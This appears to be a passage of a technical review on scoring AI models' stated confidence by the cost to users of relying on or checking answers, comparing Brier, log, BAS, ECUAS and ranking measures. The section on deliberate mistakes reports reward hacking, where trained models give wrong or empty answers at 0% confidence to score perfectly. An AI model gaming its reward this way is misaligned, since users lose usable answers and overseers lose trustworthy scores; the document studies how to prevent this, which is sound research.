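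The choice of weights can change the ranking. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of forecasts of solar flares. The US government's forecasts had lower regret than the Korean Space Weather Agency's at every threshold, so they were better on every proper score and for every user. But the Korean forecasts ranked ahead of Trinity College Dublin's on the Brier score, at 0.184 to 0.193, and last on the log score, with an infinite penalty.

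### A perfect score for a deliberate mistake

A language model chooses the answer that its confidence describes, whereas a solar observatory can't choose whether the sun flares. This creates a serious problem for both scores. If the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, *q* and *Z* are both 0 and so is the penalty. A best guess with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. Unless the model is certain of its best guess, the deliberate mistake has the better expected score.

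In the 100-question example, 50 such mistakes raised the novelist's expense from 23.5 to 32.5 but would have improved the system's average Brier score from 0.119 to 0.024.

The problem is that regret leaves out the cost a user would incur even with perfect foresight. A user who sees an answer marked "0% sure" looks it up at cost C, just as she would if she knew the answer was wrong. Her regret is therefore zero, even though the system gave her no usable answer. The same baseline ranked two systems in the wrong order for the student earlier. It does no harm when everyone forecasts the same events, because the omitted cost is then the same for all.

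Models exploit this loophole when developers train them on such scores. *Reinforcement learning* makes the kinds of replies that score well more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) first trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 to answer questions correctly, then rewarded it only for a good Brier score. Its accuracy fell to zero, but its Brier score was perfect because it gave empty or trivial answers and reported zero confidence in them.

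In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) got the same result with a smaller model, four sets of questions and both scores. Accuracy never exceeded 0.03%. Damani and colleagues prevented the collapse by letting the reward change only the part of the reply where the model discusses and states its confidence. Accuracy was then 62%, which suggests that the score is safe when the answer is fixed in advance.

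### Counting the cost of looking it up

A score that includes the missing cost gives the model a reason to answer well. In the previous section, a correct answer was worth 1 to a user, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. With a stated confidence of *q*, users with thresholds up to *q* rely on the answer and get *Z*, while the rest look it up and get *t*. For the same evenly spread crowd, the average value is:

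*qZ* + ½(1 − *q*²) = ½[1 + *Z* − (*q* − *Z*)²]

The two sides are equal because *Z* is either 0 or 1, so *Z*² = *Z*. If everyone ignored the system and looked everything up, the average value would be ½. The average saving is therefore ½[*Z* − (*q* − *Z*)²].

Twice this saving is the reward that Damani and colleagues use in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They arrived at it differently, by adding 1 point for a correct answer to a negative Brier score. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove that it equals twice the total over all thresholds. Since looking everything up costs this crowd 0.5 on average, the reward is also the share of that cost the system saves. A reward of 0.4 means a saving of 40%, and a negative reward means the crowd would do better without the system.

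An honest system's expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so a more probable answer always earns more on average, and a deliberate mistake earns nothing. In the 100-question example, the honest system would average 0.61 and the spoiled one 0.45. Right answers also never score below wrong ones, since their rewards run from 0 to 1 and those of wrong answers from −1 to 0. The plain Brier score doesn't guarantee this. At 20% confidence, it gives a right answer a penalty of 0.64 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.04. Ahmadian (2026) shows in *Minimal Superior Penalties* that a large enough extra penalty for errors corrects a similar misordering for classifiers that spread probability over several classes, while keeping the score strictly proper.

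An abstention scores 0, because every user looks the answer up and saves nothing. An honest answer with any chance of being right scores above 0 on average. Training on this reward therefore favors hedging over abstaining, which is right for users who understand the hedge and act on it.

The users' losses determine the 1-point bonus for a correct answer. When nobody relies on a wrong answer, each user loses 1 − *t* replacing it, or ½ on average, and the Brier score counts every loss double, so the bonus is 1. A smaller bonus would understate what users lose by looking things up, and deliberate mistakes on hard questions would again raise a model's score. Tan and colleagues tested this by doubling the weight on the Brier score while keeping the bonus at 1. The expected reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so a model scores higher by deliberately answering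 hard questions wrong.

It sometimes did. On questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed, doubling the weight reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 20% to 10% on the hard ones. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from between 38% and 51% to almost zero. But on another mathematics set, BigMath, doubling the weight had no effect, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. Evidently, models don't always learn to cheat in training when the scoring rewards it.

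Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for any proper score: the bonus must be at least as large as the biggest gap between the penalties for a right and a wrong answer at the same confidence. For the Brier score, the gap is (1 − *q*)² − *q*² = 1 − 2*q*, which is at most 1. For the log score, it is ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*], which grows without limit as *q* approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough. This is because the log score gives so much weight to users with thresholds near 0 that their total cost of looking up answers is infinite. For these users, looking up an answer costs almost as much as being wrong.

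With a bonus of 1 and the log score, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than an honest one whenever *p* is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a simple task in which a model predicted the next in a series of random draws. The version trained with the log score always gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence, while the Brier version got 34% right. On real questions about supplied paragraphs, however, the log version got 59.5% right, only slightly below the Brier version's 62.1%. A developer who prefers the log score can remove the problem by ignoring users with the most extreme thresholds, which makes the total cost finite.

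Tan and colleagues go further and describe every reward of this type that encourages both honest confidence and the best available answer. Apart from a constant, each is a weighted sum of the previous section's error-penalty payoffs at different thresholds, plus an optional fixed bonus for being right. That bonus is the payoff for users whose threshold is 0, so ordinary accuracy is the member of this family that puts all the weight on those users.

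### Results in training

Damani and colleagues compared their reward with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers. They trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The last column for each group is accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average reward and so the share of lookup expense saved.

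| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier | Saved | Six other sets: accuracy | Brier | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | −13% | 53.3% | 0.41 | 12% |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 26% | 53.9% | 0.46 | 8% |
| Ordinary training, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 41% | 53.9% | 0.27 | 27% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 41% | 56.2% | 0.21 | 35% |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 points to 3. On the other six sets, ordinary training made the model slightly more accurate but less useful to the imagined crowd, because it became more overconfident and gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 90%. RLCR reduced the gap on those sets from 46 points to 21, which is still large enough that a user who trusted the model's stated confidence on unfamiliar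 questions would often be misled.

A second model trained to judge the first one's answers did as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and slightly better in a separate experiment on mathematics, where it saved 58% and RLCR saved 56%. But RLCR needs only one model and, at least after training on HotpotQA, did better on new kinds of question. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA comparison with two other models. Accuracy again hardly changed, while the calibration gap fell from 38 points to 9 for one model and from 36 to 23 for the other.

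The researchers also trained a model with a single scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. This is the score for a user with a threshold of 50%. The model's accuracy matched RLCR's, but when they told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence, the gap was 31 points. The cost-loss model would predict this, since a test at that one threshold rewards a model only for knowing whether its chance of being correct is above or below 50%.

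Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from users instead, averaging an error-penalty score over all thresholds. Weighting the thresholds equally produced the correctness-plus-Brier reward, while weights of 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], cut off near 0 and 1, produced a version of the log score. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics with each reward. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the model trained with the Brier version had a calibration gap of 3 points, compared with 8 for the log version and 22 after ordinary training. The ratio of right to wrong answers improved more with the log version as thresholds rose. They used a different training algorithm for each reward, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

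They also report that the Brier version's calibration carried over to SimpleQA, where its gap of 46 points was about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. However, the small model got 5.8% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.34, so by the same calculation as in the table it saved −28%, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26% for GPT-5. Training had raised its saving from −70%, but its users would still have done better to ignore it.

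He and colleagues found a similar weakness in October 2026. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on a mixture of mathematics and HotpotQA, and measured the average saving at thresholds from 0 to 90%. Pooled over eight sets of questions, RLCR saved more than ordinary training at both sizes: 0.235 of L against 0.167 for the smaller model, and 0.236 against 0.195 for the larger. On a checked version of SimpleQA, RLCR reduced the smaller model's loss from 0.213 to 0.094, but the larger model's stayed at 0.31. The larger model had apparently learned to recognise when its reasoning was unreliable, but not when its recall was. Each setting had only one training run, so the difference between the two sizes could be partly luck.

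Other methods now commonly build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a second confidence, which the model states for its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the reward to train models that consider several possible answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) instead uses a reward that depends only on how a reply's confidence ranks among others. Such a reward can improve discrimination, but Tan and colleagues point out that it isn't proper. A user with a threshold of 80% needs to know whether an answer is more than 80% likely to be correct, and she can't learn that from a ranking.

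### How far the two views are one

For weather forecasts, the cost-loss model and proper scoring are the same theory. A proper score is a weighted sum of cost-loss users' regret, so choosing the score means choosing the weights. Using the score to rank imperfect systems counts some users more than others, even though nobody has to pick a threshold before the system reports its confidence.

For AI answers, the theories agree only if the score also includes the cost of replacing wrong answers, as the correctness-plus-Brier reward does. Even then, the result depends on assumptions about the crowd of users, including the unit for measuring its savings. BAS, for example, uses the same even spread of thresholds but measures savings in units of C, so its scores differ.

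An average also hides the effects on users with extreme thresholds. In the earlier example, finer confidence estimates for the 50 best answers cut the clinician's expense by 30%. The system's Brier score would improve by only about 3%, from 0.119 to 0.115, because only 2% of users have thresholds at least as high as hers when thresholds are evenly spread. A developer training on that average has little reason to teach a model such distinctions. The model that He and colleagues trained with RLCR stated its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so the clinician could not learn from it whether an answer was 91% or 99% likely to be right.

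## Which users to count, and in what unit

Summarizing a system's value in one number requires averaging over its users, and the choice of users can change which system scores highest. Wilks faced this problem when trying to reduce a weather forecast's value curve to a single score.

The two calibrated AI systems compared earlier show the same effect. The first gives 50 answers a confidence of 95%, 30 answers 70% and the other 20 answers 20%. The second gives all 100 answers a confidence of 90%. A user with threshold *t* who relies on an answer with probability *p* of being correct saves *p* − *t* on average, in units of L, compared with looking it up. The table gives the average saving per question for two groups of users.

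| Users' thresholds | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 0.303 | 0.405 |
| Spread evenly from 80% to 100% | 0.028 | 0.025 |

The second system is better for users with a threshold below 85%, and the first is better for those between 85% and 95%. Above 95%, neither saves anything. A company selling either system could therefore truthfully advertise it as the more valuable one by choosing which users to count.

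### Decision curves in medicine

Medical statisticians have had the same argument about models that predict disease, where the bad event is the disease and protecting means treating the patient. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced *decision curves*, which plot a model's benefit against the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. This probability is the cost-loss ratio *r*. A patient with a ratio of 5% considers an untreated case 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

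The height of the curve is the *net benefit*:

Net benefit = (share of patients who are ill and get treated) − (share who are healthy and get treated) × *r*/(1 − *r*)

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes the weight on harms as an exchange rate that puts harms and benefits on the same scale. Each point on the curve applies to patients with one cost-loss ratio, so nobody has to decide how many patients have each ratio.

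The Brier score averages over all cost-loss ratios, and *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues that this makes it misleading. In one of its examples, cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, while missing the spread lets the cancer return. A "sensitive" test detects 95% of cases of spread and wrongly flags 50% of the other patients, while a "specific" test detects 50% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

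| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at *r* = 5% | Net benefit at *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

By the Brier score, the sensitive test is much worse than treating no one, although any surgeon would want it for these patients. Part of the difference comes from treating a positive result as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%. But the specific test still scores better, 0.117 against 0.139, when each result is treated as a forecast of the actual frequency of disease among patients with that result.

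With those calibrated frequencies, patients with ratios between 2.4% and 20% should choose the sensitive test, and those between 20% and 71% the specific one. For everyone else, the choice makes no difference. An even spread of ratios contains nearly three times as many patients of the second kind as of the first, so the Brier score ranks the tests correctly for that population. But hardly anyone would want a 60% chance of spread before agreeing to a fairly harmless operation. Assel and colleagues are right that the score gives the wrong advice here, because it treats patients with high ratios as if they were as common as those with low ones.

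### Averaging over plausible users

Flores and colleagues accept this criticism but still propose averaging regret, only over ratios in a plausible range, from *a* to *b*. To calculate this average, we replace forecasts below *a* with *a* and forecasts above *b* with *b*, then compute the Brier score. We subtract the Brier score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment and divide the result by 2(*b* − *a*). Flores and colleagues derive a bounded log score in a similar way.

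For ratios from 5% to 20%, the average regret is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one, so the right test now scores better. Flores and colleagues print twice these values, for the reason given in the previous section. In their reproduction of the medical example, the model they label "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score (0.17) than a version that underestimates risk (0.15). A proper score can't rank them this way if the two differ only in calibration, so something is probably wrong with the simulation or its labels. This doesn't affect the two tests, because their scores follow directly from their error rates.

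Bounding the range of cost-loss ratios can change which model a hospital should use. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough, but they disagree on whether the threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues trained a model to focus on risks around 2%. Over all ratios, it was worse than the usual version, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 (lower is better). Between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best of four models, with a bounded score about 18% lower than the others'.

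The biostatisticians Zhu and colleagues prefer a smooth curve of weights to a range with sharp limits. Two of their example curves peak at a ratio of 1/8, where a missed case is seven times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but one is narrower. The narrower curve could describe a more uniform group of patients, or an evaluator who is more certain about what patients want. Flores and colleagues object that doctors can't easily say how wide such a curve should be, while they can often say which ratios would be absurdly low or high. That is a good practical reason for using a range. But a range of 5% to 20% ignores a patient at 4.9% and fully counts one at 5.1%, so it is worth checking that small changes to the limits don't change the ranking.

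For AI answers, a bounded score can show improvements that barely change the average over all thresholds. The finer confidence estimates, which helped the clinician earlier, raise the first system's average saving per question over all thresholds only from 0.303 to 0.305 of L. For users with thresholds between 90% and 100%, they raise the saving from 13% to 36% of what those users would spend looking everything up.

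A bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because it doesn't reward honest reporting of confidence outside the range. If a test counts only thresholds above 90%, a system can report 10% or 85% confidence in the same answer and get the same score. This is harmless in a hospital's drug reference, but the novelist, whose threshold is 40%, needs to know whether the system's confidence is 10% or 85%. A general chatbot trained on such a score might become less useful to her.

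### BAS and the unit of value

Two scores can count the same users but add up their savings in different units. Damani and colleagues' correctness-plus-Brier reward and Wu and colleagues' Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) both assume that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both compare each user's expense with the expense of looking everything up. But the correctness-plus-Brier reward measures each user's saving in units of her own L, while BAS uses units of her own C.

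In units of C, a user who relies on a correct answer saves 1, and a user who relies on a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Only users with thresholds up to the stated confidence *q* rely on the answer, so the average saving is:

∫ 1 d*t* from 0 to *q* = *q*, if the answer is correct

−∫ *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t* from 0 to *q* = *q* + ln(1 − *q*), if the answer is wrong

In units of L, the corresponding averages are *q* − ½*q*² and −½*q*². The table compares them.

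| Stated confidence | Correct, in L | Wrong, in L | Correct, in C (BAS) | Wrong, in C (BAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.495 | −0.405 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.500 | −0.490 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.99% | 0.500 | −0.500 | 1.00 | −8.21 |

At 99% confidence, one correct answer makes up for one wrong answer if we measure in units of L, but it takes nearly four in BAS. A wrong answer loses at most one half in units of L, while the loss in BAS has no limit.

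BAS still rewards honest confidence. Its expected value, *q* + (1 − *p*)ln(1 − *q*), is highest when *q* equals *p*. Unlike the plain Brier and log scores, BAS does not reward a deliberate mistake stated at 0% confidence. Such a mistake scores 0, and an honest answer with any chance of being correct scores more on average.

Since L/C equals 1/(1 − *t*), changing the unit from L to C multiplies each user's saving by 1/(1 − *t*). This factor is 1.7 for the novelist, 5 for the student and 50 for the clinician. The choice of unit therefore affects how much each user counts, even when the list of users stays the same. Wu and colleagues say that BAS, unlike the Brier score, penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Their example has one correct answer and one wrong one. A system that gives both answers 99.9% confidence has the same Brier score as one that gives both 0.1%, but their BAS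 values are −2.45 and 0.0005. In units of L, the average saving is 0.0005 for both systems, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the unit.

### Which unit is right?

Flores and colleagues give a reason to measure in L. In prostate cancer screening, patients may agree about how much survival is worth but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. L is then the same for everyone and C varies, so a saving of one-tenth of L is worth the same to each patient. Net benefit is measured in units of L − C, what a patient gains from timely treatment. Because this unit differs between patients, Flores and colleagues consider an average of net benefit over patients hard to interpret.

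This matters for AI because BAS is an average of net benefit. If we replace "ill" with "correct" and "treated" with "relied on", and use *t* for the threshold, the formula for net benefit gives exactly the payoffs BAS uses. Flores and colleagues derive the same average for disease models, apart from a misprinted sign, so their objection to averaging net benefit seems to apply to BAS too.

But the drug-dose example suggests the opposite. Looking up a dose takes the novelist, the student and the clinician roughly the same few minutes, and they differ mainly in how much they would lose if the dose were wrong. If C is the same for everyone and L varies, a saving of one-tenth of C is worth the same to each user, and BAS has the right unit. This seems the more common case among people who ask an AI the same question, though the clinician's time may be expensive and the novelist may not own a reference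 book.

Combining this unit with an even spread of thresholds is harder to defend. If everyone has the same C, L is C/(1 − *t*). Half of users would lose more than 2C from a wrong answer, one in 100 more than 100C, and one in a million more than 1,000,000C. If looking something up costs $4, as in the earlier estimate for a doctor, one user in a million would lose more than $4 million. These rare losses are so large that the average loss is infinite, and so is the BAS penalty for a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence.

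The corresponding assumption in units of L is also strange. If everyone has the same L, an even spread of cost-loss ratios means that the cost of looking up an answer is, on average, half the loss from being wrong. For a question about drug doses, that is far too high. The case for C as a unit isn't by itself a case for BAS, because someone could measure in C and assume fewer users with extreme losses.

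In practice, Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, so the penalty for a single error never exceeds 8.21. They say this keeps the calculation numerically stable, but it also leaves out users with thresholds above 99.99%, who would now look everything up regardless of the system's output.

### BAS in practice

All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested benefited their users on MedQA's medical exam questions, with BAS between 0.39 and 0.76. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy was only a rough guide to BAS. Grok-3 answered the most SimpleQA questions correctly, 33%, but scored −0.90, while GPT-oss scored −0.66 with only 12% correct.

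Two models that look alike on common measures can have very different BAS. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium got 19% and 20% of answers right. Their average gaps between confidence and accuracy were 68.1 and 68.8 points, and they ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama giving more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

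A small shift in confidence can produce such a difference. Suppose a model moves 28% of its answers, all of them wrong, from 95% confidence to 100%. Its average confidence rises by 1.4 points, but its BAS falls by 1.7, which is the whole difference between Llama and Mistral. In units of L, the average loss increases by only 0.014. So how much the two models differ depends largely on whether a few users have enormous losses.

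The researchers then recalibrated five of the models using 1,000 SimpleQA questions with known answers. They used isotonic regression, which adjusts confidences to match the share of correct answers without reversing the order of the confidences. On 1,000 new questions, Llama's score rose from −2.97 to 0.02 and GPT-4o-mini's from −3.86 to 0.001. Recalibration removed almost all the harm, but a score of 0.02 means users save only 2% of what they would spend on looking everything up. Llama would also have scored 0.02 if it had put 19% on every answer, so its confidences had almost no value beyond its overall accuracy.

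Recalibration needs little data. For GPT-oss, 50 questions worked about as well as 1,000, though ten left its score at −0.07. Wu and colleagues raised Llama's score to −0.25 without using any known answers. They asked it for three possible answers, with a probability for each, and took the most likely one. This hardly changed Llama's accuracy, and a user would still have done better to ignore the model.

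They also tested counting strict users more heavily. With weights proportional to *t*², GPT-4o's score on the AIME mathematics problems fell from −5.06 to −13.61, while DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 0.45 to 0.33. The new weights did not change the order of the three models on any of the three sets of questions. Wilks's warning matters most when each system is better for some users, and here DeepSeek-R1 may have been better for nearly all of them.

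A recent application shows how much a BAS result can depend on a detail of reporting. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair software and asked a second model, Qwen-3.8 27B, to estimate whether each attempt had succeeded, based on a record of the attempt. The agents succeeded 73% of the time. In one method, the second model stated a probability of success. In another, it judged ten times whether the repair had worked, and the share of "true" judgments was used as its confidence.

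| Method | Brier score | Share of lookup expense saved, in L | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.22 | 51% | 0.27 |
| Share of ten judgments | 0.25 | 48% | −7.58 |

The second column is accuracy minus the Brier score, as in the previous section. The methods are nearly equal by that measure, but by BAS one is useful and the other disastrous. Ten "true" judgments out of ten counted as 100% confidence, so every unanimous mistake received an extremely large penalty. An old statistical correction adds one imaginary vote for "true" and one for "false", which would turn ten out of ten into 92% and reduce the penalty for a mistake to about 1.6. A developer might reasonably take the original result as a warning never to report 100%, but it reveals little about how well the method recognizes failed repairs.

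On two other sets of tasks, the ten-judgment method averaged about −13.8. Under the original 99.99% limit on confidence, no single answer can score below −8.21, so King and colleagues must have allowed confidences closer to 100%. Their scores therefore aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

### ECUAS

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) builds on Chow's model of errors and rejections to offer a family of scores that contains both units. Each score adds up the expenses of users with different cost-loss ratios, weighting each user in proportion to *r*ⁿ⁻¹, where the evaluator chooses *n*. Lower scores are better.

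When questions have very many possible answers, the results for two values of *n* are already familiar:

- For *n* = 1, all users have equal weight in units of L. The score is the error rate plus the Brier score, or 1 minus the correctness-plus-Brier reward.
- For *n* = 0, the weight is 1/*r*, which converts each expense from units of L into units of C. The score is 1 minus BAS.

Larger values of *n* give more weight to users for whom looking up an answer costs nearly as much as being wrong. At *n* = 128, half the weight goes to users with thresholds below about 0.5%, and the score is almost the same as the error rate. Accuracy, the Brier-based reward and BAS therefore differ only in how they weight users.

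Estienne and colleagues recommend *n* = 0 when accepting a wrong answer could have severe consequences. This is sensible if those consequences would affect only a few of an application's users. If all the users have high stakes, a range of thresholds such as 95% to 99.9% describes them better, because even at *n* = 0 the score includes people with thresholds of 10%.

Their experiments show that changing *n* can reverse a ranking. They asked several models 455 trivia questions and checked the answers by hand because automatic grading was often wrong. They compared ways of measuring a model's confidence, including the probability it assigned to the words of its answer and a percentage it stated. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

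| Source of confidence | Error rate | *n* = 0 | *n* = 1 | *n* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 6.4% | 0.213 | 0.121 | 0.064 |
| Stated percentage | 5.9% | 0.503 | 0.113 | 0.062 |

The stated percentages are slightly better when measured in L but much worse in C, presumably because a few wrong answers came with a confidence near 100%. The ranking of two image classifiers also reversed. ResNet20, a small network, scored better than the much larger VGG19 at *n* = 0 (0.24 against 0.31, where lower is better) but slightly worse at *n* = 1 (0.14 against 0.13). VGG19 made fewer mistakes but was more overconfident about them.

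The derivation also shows that the best confidence for a user's decision is the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning, because she wants to know whether the answer is correct, however the model phrases it. The probability of one exact wording will usually be too low. Estienne and colleagues explain why earlier experiments found that grouping answers by meaning works better.

### The case for ranking alone

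Many researchers avoid choosing users or units by scoring only the order of a system's confidences. The usual measure is the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC. To compute it, we sort the answers from most to least confident and average the error rates among the top 1%, the top 2% and so on up to 100%. A lower AURC is better. Adding ten points to every confidence or squaring them all doesn't change the AURC, because the order stays the same.

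A good argument for this approach is that recalibration needs little data, as the results with 50 questions suggest, but can't create an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It may therefore make sense to judge a system on that ability, which its buyer can't fix. A hospital with a few hundred checked answers can find the cutoff that suits its own costs, even if the answers the system rates as 80% likely to be right are right only 60% of the time. Estienne and colleagues accept that their scores may be unsuitable for users who plan to set a threshold this way and don't need to interpret the numbers.

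Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no checked answers with which to recalibrate its confidence. If it gives 80% confidence, they can only take the number at face value or ignore it. Calibrating VGG19 on a harder set of images reduced its calibration error from 20% to 4% and its score at *n* = 0 from 0.97 to 0.50. That is a large gain for anyone who trusts the numbers, but the model's AURC got slightly worse, rising from 0.082 to 0.092. Similarly, Wilks had noted that the ROC curve, the basis of AUROC, is insensitive to bias in the forecasts and so reflects potential rather than actual skill.

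AURC also implies a choice of users. It gives equal weight to every level of coverage, and the most confident answers are included at every level, so mistakes among them count most. The two systems at the start of this section have almost the same AURC, 0.099 for the first and 0.100 for the second, but the second is better for both the novelist and the student. The first has the slightly lower, and so better, AURC because the measure gives so much weight to its 50 good answers.

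Results from King and colleagues show why a measure of ranking is still useful for diagnosis. Their method breaks the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims and multiplies the confidences. It scored 0.37, 0.08 and 0.14 on the three sets of tasks, the highest BAS they reported on each. But someone who knew each set's success rate and stated it for every task would have scored 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15. The method's AUROC, between 0.57 and 0.65, helps explain this, since 0.5 means no discrimination. Its confidences roughly reflected how often agents succeed, which is valuable when nobody has checked any results, but they gave users little help in deciding which attempts to trust.

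On the software repairs, the simpler method of asking for a probability had a higher AUROC, 0.66 against 0.57, but a lower BAS, 0.27 against 0.37, because it was overconfident. A buyer who can recalibrate should probably choose the simpler method, and one who can't should choose the other.

### Finding out who the users are

None of these papers measures the thresholds of people who use AI. The even spread is a default, used because nobody knows the real distribution. The closest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where all the cost-loss ratios that Richardson collected were below 0.2. In an even spread, only a fifth of users have ratios that low. Researchers may have studied those industries because they had so much to lose, and a raisin producer's stakes differ from those of someone asking an AI for a recipe. Still, the comparison gives some reason to suspect that an even spread contains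 too few strict users, at least in professional applications.

Researchers could get better evidence by asking users. Richardson's method for cautious weather users would carry over easily. A researcher would show people a question they recently put to a chatbot and ask how high the chance of an error would have to be before they looked up the answer. For a narrow application, a few experts might be enough to set a range, as in breast cancer treatment. For a general chatbot, the researcher would need a sample of questions as well as people, since somebody who asks 100 questions a day should count more than somebody who asks one. The same person may also accept an answer about a film's release date if it is 30% likely to be right, but require 99% for a drug interaction.

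A developer could instead estimate users' thresholds from their behavior. If a chatbot shows its confidence with each answer, the developer can record how often users open a source, run a test or ask again at each confidence level. The level at which a user stops checking gives an estimate of her threshold. This would be cheap and cover millions of people, but it measures habits rather than interests. Someone who never checks anything may have a low threshold, or she may not realize what she has to lose.

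A threshold gives only the ratio of C to L, so even a perfect survey of thresholds wouldn't settle which unit to use. One user with a threshold of 98% might lose $4 from a wrong answer, and another $400. To add up savings in money, the researcher also has to ask users how long checking takes and roughly what a mistake would cost. A researcher who thinks the richest users or the largest losses shouldn't dominate could instead give each user one vote for the system that serves her best, which requires only the thresholds.

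Choosing between two systems takes much less information. A plot of each system's savings against the threshold, like the one Wilks recommended for weather forecasts, shows where the curves cross. If one system is better at every threshold, no survey is needed. For the two systems at the start of this section, the curves cross at 85%, so a company whose users nearly all have thresholds below that should buy the second, whatever the exact distribution and whichever unit it prefers.

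## What an abstention costs and who sets the stakes

A user's threshold for trusting an answer depends on both what she could lose if it is wrong and what she can do without the system. Suppose a freelancer asks a chatbot how to report foreign income on her tax return, and a wrong answer would cost her $500. If she could find the rule on the tax office's website with $5 worth of effort, she should rely on the chatbot only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. If her alternative is an accountant who charges $150, the threshold is 70%. If it is the night of the deadline and she can't reach anyone, she will have to file late and pay a $200 penalty, so the threshold is 60%. An answer of "I don't know" costs her $5, $150 or $200, depending on her fallback.

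The fallback can also be wrong. If the accountant makes a mistake in 4% of such cases, asking him costs her an average of $150 plus 4% of $500, or $170, and her threshold falls to 66%. In general, a fallback with fee *c* and error rate *e* costs an average of *c* + *e*L, so the threshold is 1 − *c*/L − *e*. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives an equivalent condition for numerical predictions, which is that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee.

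Most scores fix the value of an abstention in advance. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) sets it at zero and varies the penalty for errors. Setting it at zero does no harm in itself, because a large error penalty can represent a good fallback. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the freelancer's three situations correspond to penalties of 99, 2.3 and 1.5. But a test with a single penalty suits all its users only if their fallbacks are equally good relative to their losses.

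*Lost in Contrast* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, uses fixed credits instead. A justified abstention earns as much as a correct answer, while an unjustified one earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer. One of its test sets, VizWiz, contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. A model gets the same score for needlessly saying that it can't read a medicine label as for misreading it, even though the person can take another photograph or ask a neighbor in the first case and may take the wrong pill in the second.

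### A price for each question

UtilityBench, the benchmark by Lei and colleagues, sets separate penalties for errors and needless refusals. Half of its 15,000 questions are answerable and come from 17 existing test sets in subjects such as medicine, law and programming. The other half have no proper answer, usually because information is missing or a premise is false. A model earns 1 point for a correct answer or a justified refusal, and loses C_R points for a needless refusal or L_i points for a wrong answer to question *i*.

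The researchers estimated each L_i by comparison, because it is easier to say which of two mistakes is worse than to put a number on either. They showed language models four questions at a time and asked which wrong answer would do the most harm, and which the least, if an ordinary adult relied on it. Two models judged each group, and more were added when the first two disagreed. A statistical model then converted the choices into an L_i for every question. They set the median at 2, citing psychological findings that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The values range from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1.

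On a question that has an answer, a model should give its answer when

*p* ≥ (L_i − C_R)/(1 + L_i)

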